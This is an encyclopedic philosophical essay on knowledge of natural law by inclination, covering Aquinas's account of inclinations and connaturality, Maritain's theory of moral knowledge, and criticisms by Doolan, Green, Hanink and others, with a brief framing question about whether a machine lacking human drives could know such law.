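# Knowledge of natural law by inclination, and whether an AI without human drives can have it

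## Natural law and the two ways of judging in Aquinas

Natural law, in moral philosophy, is a set of standards for human conduct that hold for all people because of human nature, and that people can know by reason, without a legislator to write them down. The best-known version comes from Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), the Dominican friar and theologian whose main work is the *Summa theologiae*. For Aquinas, natural law is the rational creature's share in God's ordering of things. It consists of precepts, which are directives of practical reason, the use of reason to decide what to do rather than to establish what is the case. Aquinas links these precepts to natural inclinations, the tendencies that human beings have by nature toward such things as staying alive, raising children and living with others.

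In the twentieth century the French philosopher Jacques Maritain argued that people know natural law through their natural inclinations, before any conceptual argument. If he was right, it is hard to say what a knower without those inclinations could know of natural law. An angel, as Aquinas conceives of angels, has no body to keep alive, and a machine that has learned from human moral writing has neither hunger nor children. Either might follow the wording of every precept and still lack whatever makes the precepts evident to people. The answer depends largely on what Aquinas meant by an inclination, which he discussed at length, and on how he thought inclinations affect judgement, about which he wrote surprisingly little.

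### What Aquinas means by an inclination

Aquinas uses the Latin *inclinatio* far more widely than everyday English uses "inclination", which means a mild wish that a person notices in himself. He holds that "some inclination follows every form", in the English Dominicans' translation, *The Summa Theologica* (1947). The form of a thing is the principle that makes it the kind of thing it is. Aquinas's example is fire, which by its form tends to rise and to kindle more fire, though it perceives nothing. In medieval physics a heavy stone likewise tends toward its proper place. In *De veritate*, a set of disputed questions on truth, Aquinas says that each being naturally tends to a good that suits it, and that whatever has being desires to continue in being. He applies this to air as well as to animals, so "desires" cannot mean a feeling.

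Justin Matchulat (2021) stresses the same point in *Thomas Aquinas on Natural Inclinations*. He observes that Aquinas treats *inclinatio* and *appetitus* (appetite) as interchangeable, does not describe inclinations as felt or conscious states, and has a separate word, *concupiscentia*, for desire as an emotion. Matchulat likes the translation "directedness", which Mark Murphy adopted from Alasdair MacIntyre, because it does not suggest feeling. People can become aware of their natural inclinations, which may give rise to felt longings, but the inclinations exist whether or not anyone feels them. It follows that a being that feels nothing can still have inclinations in Aquinas's sense, provided it has a nature with tendencies of its own toward what completes it.

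Aquinas contrasts this natural appetite with the appetite that follows cognition. A thing that cannot perceive or think has only its own form, and tends only as that form inclines it. An animal also takes in the forms of other things through its senses, so it can want what it perceives. In Matchulat's example, a dog tends by nature to keep itself alive by eating, and when it smells the dinner its owner has put out, it also comes to want that particular food. It may also smell chocolate and want that, although chocolate is bad for dogs. Human beings have sensory appetites too, but they also have a will, which Aquinas calls the intellectual appetite because it responds to what the intellect judges good. Someone who meets a potential friend and sees that the friendship would be good comes to want it in this way. The will can also want things that the senses never present, such as knowledge and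 the virtues, which are Aquinas's examples.

Desires that follow perception or thought can therefore go wrong, whereas natural inclinations, on this account, always point toward something really good. Aquinas explains their reliability by tracing them to a knower, God, who made the natures and gave them their direction. Matchulat considers the objection that a dog's tendencies come from a long evolutionary history and need no author. He replies that Aquinas allowed for genuine natural causes working under a first cause, so both explanations can be true, just as water boils both because it has reached 100 degrees and because somebody is making tea. This answers the charge that evolution refutes Aquinas, but the guarantee of reliability still depends on God. Matchulat agrees that without a divine source, the theory would be open to the argument that evolution gives no assurance that our inclinations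 track real goods.

### Natural law as a share in eternal law

Aquinas connects inclination with law in question 91 of the *Summa*, *The Different Kinds of Law*. He has already argued that God's reason governs the whole universe, and he calls this plan of government the eternal law. He says that a law is a rule and measure, and that it can exist either in the one who measures or in the thing measured. Since providence governs everything, everything has some share in the eternal law. The eternal law imprints on creatures inclinations toward their proper acts and ends, and they share in it through these inclinations.

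Aquinas holds that rational creatures share in the eternal law in a more excellent way than other creatures, because they take part in providence by providing for themselves and for others. He calls this rational sharing natural law. Non-rational animals also share in the eternal law, but he calls their share "law" only by likeness, because law belongs to reason. A dog therefore has natural inclinations, but these are not enough to give it natural law in the strict sense.

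Aquinas does not discuss the opposite case in that article, a reasoner whose inclinations are unlike ours. But he says in one of his replies that all our reasoning begins from principles we know naturally, and that all our desire for means begins from a natural desire for the ultimate end. He concludes that the first directing of our acts toward their end must also come about through natural law. He does not say whether people come to know the principles through the desire.

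### The first precept and the three ranks of inclination

The central text is article 2 of question 94, *The Natural Law*, which nearly every later writer on the subject has had to interpret. In it, Aquinas asks whether natural law contains one precept or many, and answers that it contains many, all with a single root.

Aquinas says the precepts of natural law are to practical reason what the first principles of demonstration are to theoretical reason. A geometer cannot prove everything and has to start from principles that need no proof, and practical reasoning has starting points of the same sort. Aquinas calls them *per se nota*, usually translated "self-evident". A proposition is self-evident when its predicate belongs to the notion of its subject, so that anyone who understands the terms sees that it is true. Some of these propositions, such as "every whole is greater than its part",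 are evident to everyone. Others are evident only to the learned. For example, someone who knows that an angel has no body sees at once that an angel does not fill up a place, but someone who does not know this will not. A self-evident proposition therefore need not be obvious or innate.

A proposition can be self-evident without being true by definition. In *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, a close commentary on Aquinas's article, Germain Grisez (1965) gives the example "Rust is an oxide". Nobody finds this truth by inspecting the word "rust", which a child may use correctly, knowing that rust forms on metal, without knowing any chemistry. Yet the proposition cannot be derived from any prior principle, and a person who understands well enough what rust is can see that. Grisez adds that the basic precepts of natural law are on the whole self-evident to everyone, not only in themselves,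 but he makes exceptions. For example, that one should love God above all is self-evident in itself but not to all people, because we cannot grasp God as we grasp ordinary things.

Next Aquinas looks for the first notion in each field. Whatever people apprehend, they apprehend as being something, so the first principle of all thought rests on the notion of being. This principle is that one may not affirm and deny the same thing at the same time. Practical reason aims at action, and every agent acts for an end, which it treats as good. Good is therefore the first thing that practical reason grasps, and the first precept of practical reason is, in Grisez's translation, "Good is to be done and pursued, and evil is to be avoided." All the other precepts rest on this one, but Grisez warns against thinking that people deduce them from it. Geometry likewise depends on the principle of non-contradiction,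 but nobody deduces geometry from that principle.

Aquinas brings in inclination only at this point. He argues that because good has the character of an end, reason naturally apprehends everything toward which human beings have a natural inclination as good and worth pursuing, and the contraries as evils to avoid. The order of the precepts therefore follows the order of the inclinations, which he sorts by how widely other creatures share them.

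| Human beings share the relevant nature with | Their inclination is toward | Example of a precept |
|---|---|---|
| all substances | keeping themselves in being | preserve human life and ward off what threatens it |
| the other animals | the union of male and female, and the raising of offspring | bring up one's children |
| no other animal, since reason is proper to them | knowing the truth about God, and living in society | avoid ignorance; do not offend the people one has to live with |

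Aquinas states precepts only for the rational inclinations. For the other two ranks, he names the matters that belong to natural law and leaves readers to formulate the precepts. Elsewhere in the *Summa*, as Matchulat notes, he argues that suicide is wrong partly because it goes against the inclination to self-preservation. His list of inclinations is probably not complete, since in other works and other parts of the *Summa* he mentions natural inclinations to set aside time for sleep, food and spiritual refreshment, and to know the future by human means.

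Some of the inclinations Aquinas ranks depend on a body more than others. Mating and child-rearing require one. Self-preservation belongs to every substance, so a bodiless thing could have some version of it, though hardly the one that gives rise to precepts about food and physical danger. The inclinations to know the truth and to live with others belong to reason. A creature that differed from us only in lacking an animal body would therefore lose some of these inclinations entirely and others only in part.

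Aquinas also denies that an inclination is a rule by itself. The inclinations of our sensual and combative sides belong to natural law only so far as reason regulates them. One objection is that there cannot be one law for all, because some people are inclined to pleasures and others to honours. Aquinas replies that reason ought to direct the inclinations of our other powers. In article 3 he adds an inclination that does not depend on any particular appetite. Human beings are inclined to act according to reason because their form is a rational soul, just as fire is inclined by its form to give heat.

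According to article 4, everyone knows the most general principles of natural law, and they hold for everyone. The conclusions drawn from them can have exceptions. It follows from "act in accordance with reason" that one should return what another person has left in one's keeping, but this rule fails when the owner means to use the thing against one's country. People may also fail to know a conclusion that does hold, because passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition has distorted their reason. Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong in banditry. He uses the term synderesis for the mind's settled disposition to grasp the first precepts through experience, rather than for innate knowledge of them.

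Article 2 does not explain how the inclinations help reason to apprehend the goods. Aquinas asserts that the inclinations match the goods, then turns to their ranking. Matchulat, who has his own proposal, grants that Aquinas does not go into much detail about the psychology.

### Judging by inclination and judging by study

Aquinas does explain how an inclination can guide a judgement, in two passages well outside his treatment of law. One is in the opening question of the *Summa*, *The Nature and Extent of Sacred Doctrine*, where he asks whether theology is a kind of wisdom. An objector argues that it is not, since people acquire theology by study, whereas wisdom is a gift of the Holy Spirit. Aquinas answers that wisdom has to do with judging, and that there are two ways to judge. A person with a virtuous habit judges by inclination, and he judges correctly how to act in accord with that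 virtue because he is inclined toward such acts. A person versed in moral science, the moral knowledge gained by study and reasoning, can judge the acts of a virtue by cognition even if he lacks that virtue.

The other passage, from a later discussion of the gift of wisdom, contains the example that almost everyone quotes. Aquinas writes that right judgement can come from the perfect use of reason or from "a certain connaturality with the matter about which one has to judge". Connaturality here means a fit between the judge's own nature or character and the thing judged. A man who has learned moral science judges rightly about chastity by reasoned inquiry, while a man who has the habit of chastity does so by connaturality. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, discussed in John Haldane's *Aquinas and Anscombe on Connaturality and Moral Knowledge* (2024), described the same thing using generosity.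 She says that a person with no meanness in him easily sees that an act would be ungenerous, or else the act never occurs to him. He need not put the judgement into words, because his inclination against the act is already a sort of perception of its meanness.

Aquinas says both men judge rightly about chastity. He distinguishes them by how they reach their judgments, without calling the student's judgments inferior. Judging by connaturality still uses the intellect. He explains that the gift of wisdom has its cause in the will, because it comes from charity, the love that unites a person to God. But its essence is in the intellect, because judging is an act of the intellect.

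The student of morals lacks the habit of chastity, but he is still a human being with every natural inclination in the table above. The example therefore does not show that a knower can do without inclinations altogether. Aquinas does not say here whether someone without them could learn moral science.

There is a wider gap between these passages and question 94. When Aquinas speaks of judging by inclination, the inclination belongs to a virtue, and he uses the virtue as an analogy for the judgement about divine things that the Holy Spirit gives. He does not mention the precepts of natural law in either place. When he speaks of natural inclinations in question 94, he describes the precepts as self-evident and never says that people know them by connaturality. Everyone has the natural inclinations and knows the first precepts, but only chaste people judge by chastity. The habit of a virtue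 also guides judgement about particular acts, while the precepts are general. In article 3 he adds that nature does not at first incline people toward many virtuous acts, which they discover by reasoned inquiry to be useful for living well.

There are still respectable grounds for connecting natural law with judgement by inclination. In his discussion of moral virtue, Aquinas says that custom "becomes a second nature, and produces an inclination similar to a natural one", in the English edition. Matchulat adds that Aquinas calls the natural inclinations seeds of the virtues, and uses the word "connaturality" for the fit between a thing and the good it tends toward by nature. Matchulat reasons that if the inclinations of an acquired second nature can guide judgement, those of our first nature probably do so too. This inference is sensible and uses Aquinas's own vocabulary, but it is still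 Matchulat's. A stone has the same kind of fit with its proper place and knows nothing because of it, so the shared word isn't enough to show that natural inclinations yield knowledge.

Haldane finds what Aquinas says on this topic "rather sketchy" and notes that he seldom applies the word "connatural" to moral knowledge, though he expresses much the same idea in other terms. Anscombe, who searched Aquinas with a lexicon, found that he mainly uses the word for what beings of a certain nature readily know, as embodied minds like ours readily know material things. She could not find him using it in the way she wanted, which Haldane takes to be for a virtuous person's recognition of human dignity. Maritain read the passages on virtue and the article on natural law as parts of one theory, and had to supply the connecting steps himself.

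## How moral judgement arises from inclination in Maritain

Maritain supplied those steps around 1950, in three texts that overlap a good deal. He had attended the lectures of Henri Bergson, a philosopher known for his interest in intuition, before he became a Catholic in 1906 and turned to Aquinas. The fullest text is a lecture course he gave near Paris in the summer of 1950, published after his death from a stenographic transcript that he never fully revised. William Sweet (2012) translates parts of the first two lectures in *Modern Political Thought from Hobbes to Maritain*. Much of the opening lecture also appears in *Man and the State* (1951). In February 1951 Maritain read a shorter paper, "On Knowledge through Connaturality", to the Metaphysical Society of America, and it became a chapter of *The Range of Reason*. Much of this material is available in English in the collection *Natural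 Law: Reflections on Theory and Practice*.

In these texts, Maritain takes for granted that everyone shares the same human nature, and asks how people come to know what it requires. He does not try to prove that natural law exists.

### The law in human nature and the law as people know it

Maritain distinguishes two elements in natural law. The ontological element is the law as it exists in human nature, and the gnoseological element is the law as people know it.

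Maritain explains the ontological element with a deliberately crude example. A piano exists to produce musical sounds, and if it doesn't, somebody must tune it or throw it out. Plants, dogs and horses likewise have what he calls a "normality of functioning", the way in which a thing of that structure ought to grow and behave. This "ought" has the same non-moral sense as when we say that a normal eye ought to be able to read letters on a blackboard from a certain distance. It becomes moral only with free beings, who can choose whether to put themselves in tune with the ends of their nature.

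In this sense natural law covers the whole of morality, including duties that nobody has thought of yet. Maritain holds that new situations raise new questions about human nature, and that not every rule lies ready-made in it. One of his examples is genocide, which the United Nations had recently condemned. Another is the workers' share in running a business, which would have meant nothing to cave dwellers. Around 1950 Cardinal Frings was defending this share as a natural right, while Pope Pius XII denied that it was an absolute one.

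Natural law has a gnoseological element because a law binds only once someone has promulgated it, that is, made it known. Maritain infers that natural law has the force of law only so far as people know it. He holds that everyone knows without fail that one must do good and avoid evil, and knows this through the concepts involved. He calls this principle the preamble to natural law. The law itself is the set of things to do and not to do that follow from the principle, and people have learned these slowly and with many mistakes. Montaigne remarked that some peoples thought incest and theft virtuous. Maritain replies that this is no more evidence against natural law than a mistake in addition is evidence against arithmetic.

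The comparison with arithmetic raises a difficulty for Maritain. Anyone who doubts a sum can work through it again, but on his account people did not reach the basic precepts by steps, so they have no steps to recheck. Grisez makes a different objection, that for Aquinas the precepts of practical reason are themselves the natural law and so cannot exist undiscovered.

### From inclination to judgement

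In the 1951 paper, Maritain starts from Aquinas's two ways of judging but uses fortitude as his example, where Aquinas used chastity. He says the brave man may know no moral philosophy and still answer a question about fortitude by consulting "what we are and the inner bents or propensities of our own being". Maritain goes further than Aquinas in thinking that the brave man will know the virtue as well as the philosopher does, and probably better.

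Maritain then extends this description from acquired virtues to the inclinations all humans have by nature, and so to the precepts of natural law. Gregory Doolan argues in *Maritain, St. Thomas Aquinas, and the First Principles of the Natural Law* that this misreads Aquinas.

For Maritain, moral judgement begins with the essential inclinations, those that belong to human nature as such. Some concern matters of animal instinct, such as staying alive or mating, but he insists that in a human being even these are "reason-permeated". He compares them to light that has passed through a crystal. The crystal is reason, working at a level of the mind that he calls unconscious or preconscious. The inclinations that reach a person's moral judgement are therefore never bare urges. On this view, a mother's attachment to her child includes some understanding before she consciously thinks about it.

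This stage matters because it distinguishes Maritain's theory from the advice to follow one's instincts, but he explains it mainly through the image of the crystal. He does not say what reason does to an inclination at this level, or how a person could recognise an inclination that had not passed through reason.

The person then faces a possible act, such as killing a rival, as Cain killed Abel. The intellect grasps as good what is consonant with the essential inclinations, and as bad what is dissonant with them. Maritain writes that the intellect listens to a melody that deep-rooted tendencies produce in the person. As in Aquinas, the intellect still makes the judgement, but inclination takes the place that a premise would have in an argument.

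For Maritain, the intellect can consult only tendencies that are somehow present in a person's experience of himself, whereas Aquinas's inclinations need not be felt. A being might therefore have inclinations in Aquinas's sense but none that its intellect could consult in the way Maritain describes.

It is not entirely clear what role concepts play in the judgement. In the lectures Maritain denies that the judgement is based on concepts. But Lex Christianorum's *Jacques Maritain and Natural Law* (2010), a series of posts on a Catholic blog, quotes another version of the same passage, in which he says that the knowledge results from "a conceptualization bound to the essential inclinations". That wording is easier to defend, because a person who judges that it is wrong to kill must have some notion of killing, or he would merely be recoiling from something. The judgement can still involve concepts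 without being based on them.

At the end of the process the person holds a firm belief but may be unable to say why. Whether this belief counts as knowledge is an old question. Sweet includes it among the principal criticisms of Maritain, along with the complaint that a belief of this kind cannot establish that anything is a natural law. Kai Nielsen (1959) criticised the Thomist theory of natural law in the journal *Natural Law Forum*, and Vernon Bourke replied there with *Natural Law, Thomism* (1960). Bourke separates the way most people grasp natural law from the way a moral expert explains it. He says Maritain writes as an expert about people who are not experts, and that they differ from him roughly as a natural singer differs from a trained singing teacher. In Bourke's view, their grasp of natural law is a mixture of low-grade thinking and feeling, sometimes close to animal feeling,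 and Maritain cannot make it any clearer than it is.

That fairly answers the complaint that Maritain's descriptions are obscure, but it does not explain why such a vague attitude should count as knowledge, since vague attitudes can be mistaken.

Maritain calls moral philosophy "a sort of after-knowledge" because people had discovered the moral law before there was any moral philosophy. In his view, the philosopher's work is to analyse that law, justify it by concepts and reasoning, and clear it of deviations caused by the coarseness of our nature and the accidents of social history. Philosophers can often present a precept as a conclusion from more general principles, and Maritain thinks this tempts commentators to suppose that people first reached the precept in that way. He finds the same mistake in the theories of natural law that followed Hugo Grotius in the seventeenth century, which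 treated morality as a kind of geometry.

Maritain treats moral knowledge as the most widespread form of knowledge by inclination. A Christian mystic knows God through charity, which creates a likeness between the soul and God, whereas concepts, as Lex Christianorum quotes Maritain, make divine things known only "at a distance". Maritain also recognises a natural mysticism, in Plotinus and in Indian contemplation, in which a person empties the intellect of every image and idea to experience the bare existence of the self. A poet knows through emotion, by which the intellect obscurely grasps some reality as one with the poet's own self. Mystical experience tends toward silence and poetic knowledge toward a finished work, while moral knowledge by inclination is used in a person's free decisions. The mystic and the poet need something that not everyone has, but Maritain thinks all people have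 the inclinations needed to know natural law because they are human. He excludes metaphysics from knowledge by inclination because it proceeds by concepts and reasoning, and he warns that people who confuse the two spoil both.

### Three consequences

Maritain draws three consequences from the claim that people know natural law through inclination. One is that natural law, as a body of known rules, contains only what people know in this way. Rules they work out by reasoning fall outside it, even when human nature requires them. Maritain assigns these rules to the law of nations, which he would prefer to call the common law of civilisation. His examples are that one should not condemn anyone without a hearing and that one should treat prisoners of war humanely, both of which he thinks people deduce from something more basic.

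Some rules belong to both natural law and the law of nations. People may know that they should obey the laws of their group because they naturally tend to live in society. They may also deduce this rule from the premise that human beings should live in society. Maritain treats the rule against killing the same way.

On Maritain's account, then, whether a person knows a rule as natural law depends on how he knows it, whatever the rule is. Two people may believe equally firmly that killing is forbidden, and only one of them may know it as natural law. Someone without the relevant inclinations could still make deductions, but he would have to take their starting principles on the word of others, because people know those principles through inclination. He could see for himself only the preamble, that good is to be done and evil avoided, because that depends on concepts.

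Maritain also concludes that people cannot demonstrate the precepts of natural law. They did not reach these precepts by argument, and unless they take up philosophy they cannot justify their most fundamental moral beliefs. He takes this as a sign of the beliefs' "essential naturality, and therefore of their greater validity".

Maritain trusts knowledge of natural law gained through inclination because he thinks God's reason alone produces it. He argues that human reason neither creates natural law nor makes it known, since God created human nature and makes the law known through its inclinations. A belief reached by argument can be wrong because the argument is flawed, but a belief that comes through the inclinations alone has, in Maritain's phrase, a "more than human rationality".

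The argument as it stands does not show that beliefs are more valid because people cannot justify them. Even if people can never justify what they know by inclination, they also hold prejudices and taboos that they cannot defend. The Germans in Caesar's report, who saw nothing wrong in banditry, would probably have had trouble defending that opinion too. The inability to give reasons is evidence that a belief is natural only if it is more common among natural beliefs than among inherited ones. It may be about equally common among both, and in that case finding that someone cannot defend a belief is almost no evidence of where they got it.

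Maritain restricts the point to people's most fundamental moral beliefs, but this helps only if we can tell which beliefs those are. If a fundamental belief is one that rests on no other, a slaveholder's conviction that some people are natural servants may count as fundamental. If it is instead one that people know through inclination, Maritain has assumed what he set out to show.

Maritain is still right that a person's inability to justify a basic moral belief does not show that the belief is irrational. Justification has to stop somewhere. Most people are surer that it is wrong to torture a child than they are of any theory that explains why, and it would be odd to call them irrational for this. To show that this inability counts in the belief's favour, Maritain needs God to be the author of the inclinations. He also has to know that the belief came from one of those inclinations rather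 than from upbringing or self-interest.

Maritain accepts that his theory depends on God, but he thinks people can recognise the authority of the precepts before they know that God exists, just as they trust reason in other matters before they have proved anything about its source. He thinks those who remain unaware of God will eventually ask why they should obey. Bourke reaches a similar result in answering an objection he finds throughout Nielsen's article, that one cannot get an "ought" from an "is". Without God, he says, the moral "ought" means only that a person must do certain things and avoid others or accept an unfulfilled and imperfect human life.

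### Historical growth and dynamic schemes

If natural law is the same for everyone and everyone has the inclinations, why have peoples disagreed so much about morals? Maritain answers that the inclinations "either developed or were released" over history, and that moral knowledge grew with them. People came to see the most basic precepts less dimly and became aware of further ones.

Maritain's main example is the rights of man. Ancient and medieval writers on natural law paid more attention to duties than to rights. As Maritain tells it, moral and social experience in the eighteenth century set free the inclinations that concern the rights of the person, and these inclinations made people aware of those rights. He thinks the philosophers of the time then explained the discovery badly, basing rights on the individual's own will and losing sight of duties. By distinguishing first knowledge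 from after-knowledge, he can credit the Enlightenment with a moral discovery and still reject its philosophy.

What people knew at the beginning was not a list of rules. Maritain speaks of "dynamic schemes", general frameworks that different peoples filled in differently. He gives these examples:

- taking a man's life is unlike taking the life of any other animal;
- the family group must have some fixed form;
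- sexual relations must stay within certain limits;
- human beings have to turn toward the Invisible;
- human beings have to live together under some rules and prohibitions.

Maritain warns that even these sentences are too conceptual and precise, and so misrepresent what early people grasped. "Thou shalt not kill" is much more definite than they are. A people that sacrificed its captives could still have been following the scheme about killing, provided it treated the death of a man as graver than the death of a goat. He uses this looseness to explain how customs can vary so greatly while the underlying knowledge is the same everywhere. People make errors as they fill the schemes with content, and corrupted inclinations may add to those errors.

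Maritain also says that people expressed this knowledge in social patterns before they expressed it in personal judgements, and that it grew inside the "double protecting tissue" of human inclinations and human society. In his theory, a person grows up among customs that already embody what earlier generations grasped, so he does not have to work out morality alone by looking inward. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes it harder to distinguish what a person knows through his own inclinations from what he has learned from his elders.

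The schemes are hard to refute because they are so loose. Maritain thinks that ethnology, the comparative study of peoples, tends to confirm them. It probably does, but a group with no rules at all about killing, kinship or sex would have had difficulty surviving long enough to be studied, so the pattern could reflect either shared inclinations or simply what any lasting group needs. Lex Christianorum, written by a self-described amateur, complains that knowledge of this kind would be "disappointingly thin". Maritain can reply that it has to be thin if all peoples are to share it, but thinner knowledge gives less guidance to someone who is unsure what to do.

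### The human rights agreement of 1948

Maritain found support for his view in the events of his own time. During the work on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted on 10 December 1948, its agency for education and culture, UNESCO, conducted a worldwide survey about the basis of human rights. Jacques Havet, who coordinated the project, wrote that the replies reflected "nearly all ideological approaches". Maritain promoted the resulting report and wrote an introduction to the published volume. His part in drafting the Declaration itself was marginal, according to *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018).

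In *Man and the State*, Maritain recalls that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a draft list of rights. In the Catholic Herald's wording, they agreed "providing we are not asked why". V. Bradley Lewis attributes this remark to Maritain himself. Elinor Gardner quotes Maritain's estimate that such agreement is "doubtless very little" but enough to undertake a great work.

The episode fits his theory. If people know basic moral truths through shared inclinations and build their philosophies afterwards, we should expect them to agree about what to do while disagreeing about why. Maritain says that nobody has to follow Rousseau to recognise the rights of the individual, or Marx to recognise economic rights.

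The agreement has limits as evidence, though. The people who agreed on the list had rival reasons for it, which they kept quiet to reach a consensus. This fits Maritain's view that theories come after moral convictions, but it does not illustrate his claim that people cannot justify their deepest beliefs. The participants had also just lived through a world war, which gave them a strong motive to agree whatever the source of their convictions.

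Maritain's classification of rights causes a further difficulty. He assigns the rights to existence and to personal freedom to natural law in the strict sense. But he traces the right to vote to positive law, which legislators make, and the freedoms from want and fear to the law of nations. The Declaration contains a right to vote and a right to a fair hearing. So by his own account, a good part of what people agreed on in 1948 is not known by inclination.

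The Catholic Herald objected in 2023 that what people want in practice depends on what they believe about the world, so cooperation that leaves religious and philosophical truth aside is bound to be fragile. Maritain never claimed that the agreement would settle disputes over how to apply the rights. A government that signs for its own reasons may well interpret the text by those reasons later.

### Telling sound inclinations from corrupted ones

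People find in themselves tendencies to cruelty, domination and revenge as well as to caring for children and living in peace, and the bad ones can feel just as natural. Maritain admits that "warped, deviated, or perverted inclinations" mix with the authentic ones. Aquinas's guarantee covers only the inclinations that God gave to human nature, and introspection alone does not show a person which ones those are.

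Catherine Green's *It Takes One to Know One* illustrates the problem with a *New Yorker* cartoon in which a judge looks at a plaintiff who could be his twin and announces, "Surely, not guilty." The judge has an affinity with the plaintiff, but we would call his verdict prejudice. Green also gives the example of a confidence trickster, who has a sure feeling for a likely victim. He too seems to know by affinity, and he uses the knowledge badly.

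Green's solution relies on *habitus*, the scholastic term for a stable disposition acquired by repeatedly acting toward some end. The judge only likes what resembles him, whereas someone with connatural knowledge has thought carefully about an end, acted on it many times and shaped his character to it, until he recognises it without reflection. The trickster has done this too, but Green classes his skill as what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has. Prudence also requires that the goal be good. To illustrate how people miss a good goal, she uses the Thomist Yves Simon's image of walkers heading for a house in the woods whose lights keep disappearing from view. She concedes that because people choose their own means to happiness, their connaturality with a good "may be radically defective".

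This is a good account of acquired virtue, but it does not carry over to natural law. For Green, connatural knowledge differs from prejudice because "significant thoughtful judgments have prepared the way". Maritain holds that people knew the basic precepts before making any such judgements, from the time of the cave man. So at the level where natural law is supposed to begin, his theory lacks the prior judgements that Green uses to tell knowledge from prejudice.

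James Hanink, in *Maritain, Connaturality, and the American Family*, raises the same worry from a Christian standpoint. He asks how our inclinations can still attune the intellect to natural law on marriage and children when original sin has damaged them and unjust institutions have shaped them further. He follows Maritain in holding that sin weakened the development of our natural ordering toward virtue but left its root intact, and that grace can heal the damage. This account does not give believers a way to tell when their inclinations have been healed.

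Hanink appeals to moments of insight to counter the influence of institutions. He draws on John Henry Newman's contrast between opinions that people hold out of habit, like the politics they grew up with, and the assent they give when they meet the facts. He also draws on the philosopher Dietrich von Hildebrand, who asked readers to suspend their theories and attend to what experience presents. One of Hanink's examples is an advertisement for ultrasound equipment that showed an unborn child's face. Another is Gordon Comstock, a character in a George Orwell novel, who grasps what the word "baby" means only when he and his girlfriend are considering an abortion.

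People who disagree with Hanink about abortion can also describe vivid experiences, such as those of the pregnant woman's situation, and neither side can tell from vividness alone whether its perception is distorted. His remedy also changes the theory. He says that inclinations can attune the intellect only to the extent that they are well ordered. If we learn through insight whether they are, then the intellect judges the inclinations before it takes guidance from them.

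Maritain uses history to identify the genuine inclinations. He says philosophers cannot list them in advance, because nothing is more difficult to know. He counts as genuine those that have led people, over the immense human past, to the rules that humanity has recognised most definitely and most generally, starting with the oldest communities. In the 1951 paper he writes that the history of moral conscience has separated the essential inclinations from the accidental, warped or perverted ones.

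Lex Christianorum calls this a sort of *vox populi*, an appeal to the voice of the people. It does look circular, because people know natural law through genuine inclinations but identify those inclinations by the moral rules they have led to. Maritain avoids the simplest kind of circle because, for him, human nature makes an inclination genuine and general recognition is only evidence of this. An anthropologist could also establish which rules are old, widespread and lasting without judging them morally.

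Applied in that neutral way, however, the test of age and general recognition gives results that Maritain would reject. Slavery was ancient and very widespread, and the belief that nobody may own another person became general only recently. Maritain mentions the American fugitive slave law of 1850, when many people believed in conscience that helping a runaway was a crime against property. He uses the case to show that newly recognised rights have to struggle against older ones, but by this test the slave owners would have had the better claim. The workers' share in management, which he treats as a possible new precept of natural law, would also fail.

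Maritain can reply that conscience has advanced since then. But to call the change an advance rather than a deviation, he must already know which inclinations are sound, so here his argument does become circular. Lex Christianorum points out that moral knowledge can be lost as well as gained. Maritain calls the progress of moral conscience the most unquestionable instance of progress in humanity, and expects it to continue as long as history lasts. He also says that natural law will appear in its full perfection only when the Gospel has penetrated human life to its depths, which suggests that he measures progress partly by Christian teaching. That teaching would be an independent standard, but people know it by revelation, not by inclination.

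A defender might answer that all basic sources of knowledge have this problem. Nobody can check the senses without using them, and we do not reject science for that reason. The parallel is only partly fair, because a person can check sight against touch, and a prediction based on observation can fail. The closest equivalent in morals is agreement among peoples who had no contact with one another, and that supports little more than the dynamic schemes.

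Maritain's best way of telling sound inclinations from corrupted ones is probably to rely on moral philosophy, which he gives the task of removing deviations from the precepts of natural law. Opponents of slavery did something similar when they asked what could entitle one person to own another and showed that the usual answers were inconsistent. But if such arguments are needed to tell the inclinations apart, then human reason helps make natural law known, which Maritain denied.

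## What other Thomists accept and reject in Maritain

Several later Thomists think Maritain went too far in denying that human reason makes natural law known. They agree that natural inclinations have something to do with how people know its precepts, since Aquinas plainly connects the two in question 94, but they disagree about what the inclinations do. Gregory Doolan denies that they play the role Maritain described. Others treat inclination as one of several ways of knowing natural law, or as an influence on the mind that the knower never notices.

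### Doolan on self-evident precepts

Maritain allowed that people know one practical principle through its concepts, that one must do good and avoid evil. Doolan finds several such principles in Aquinas, because Aquinas compares practical reason to theoretical reason, which has more than one first principle. Two of his examples are the duties to love God and to love one's neighbour, which Aquinas treats as self-evident in his discussion of the Ten Commandments. On Doolan's reading, people know the duty to love their neighbour through nature and the duty to love God through faith.

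Aquinas says that a person has to learn through the senses what a whole and a part are, and then sees at once that the whole is greater than its part. Doolan thinks we come to know precepts about action in the same way. As soon as someone understands what a human being is and what it is to take a life, he recognises that killing is wrong. If Doolan is correct, Maritain was wrong to suppose that humanity came to know the basic precepts gradually, because anyone who has the concepts already knows the whole precept.

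Doolan supports this with an article in which Aquinas sorts the moral precepts of the Old Testament by how much thought they need. Everyone judges at once by reason that they should honour their parents and should not kill or steal. Only wise people work out certain other duties, such as standing up before the aged, and they must teach these to everyone else. Some precepts, such as the ban on carved images, need divine instruction. Aquinas treats the bans on killing and stealing as conclusions from the duties to love God and neighbour, so they are not strictly self-evident, but they take so little thought that everyone reaches them. Aquinas therefore thinks people reason to these precepts, if only briefly, whereas Maritain says they do not reason at all.

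The other part of the case concerns how the intellect works. Aquinas describes three acts of the intellect. In simple apprehension it forms a concept, in composition and division it joins or separates concepts to make a judgement, and in reasoning it draws a conclusion from judgements. A precept is a judgement, so it needs concepts, and a more specific precept, such as the ban on killing one's father, also needs reasoning. Doolan finds no act in this scheme that corresponds to Maritain's "listening to an inner melody". Maritain knew that Aquinas calls the specific precepts "quasi" conclusions, but he warned against taking the comparison with theoretical reasoning too literally. He also granted that Aquinas does not say outright that people know natural law by inclination, but maintained that Aquinas meant this.

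This is a largely convincing reading of Aquinas. He does say that more than one first precept is self-evident, so people must grasp these precepts by understanding their terms. But the scheme of three acts rules out less than Doolan needs. Judging is one of the acts, and Aquinas says that the chaste man judges by connaturality. A judgement can consist of concepts and still arise from an inclination. The scheme does exclude moral knowledge without concepts, which Maritain seems to describe in some passages but not in others.

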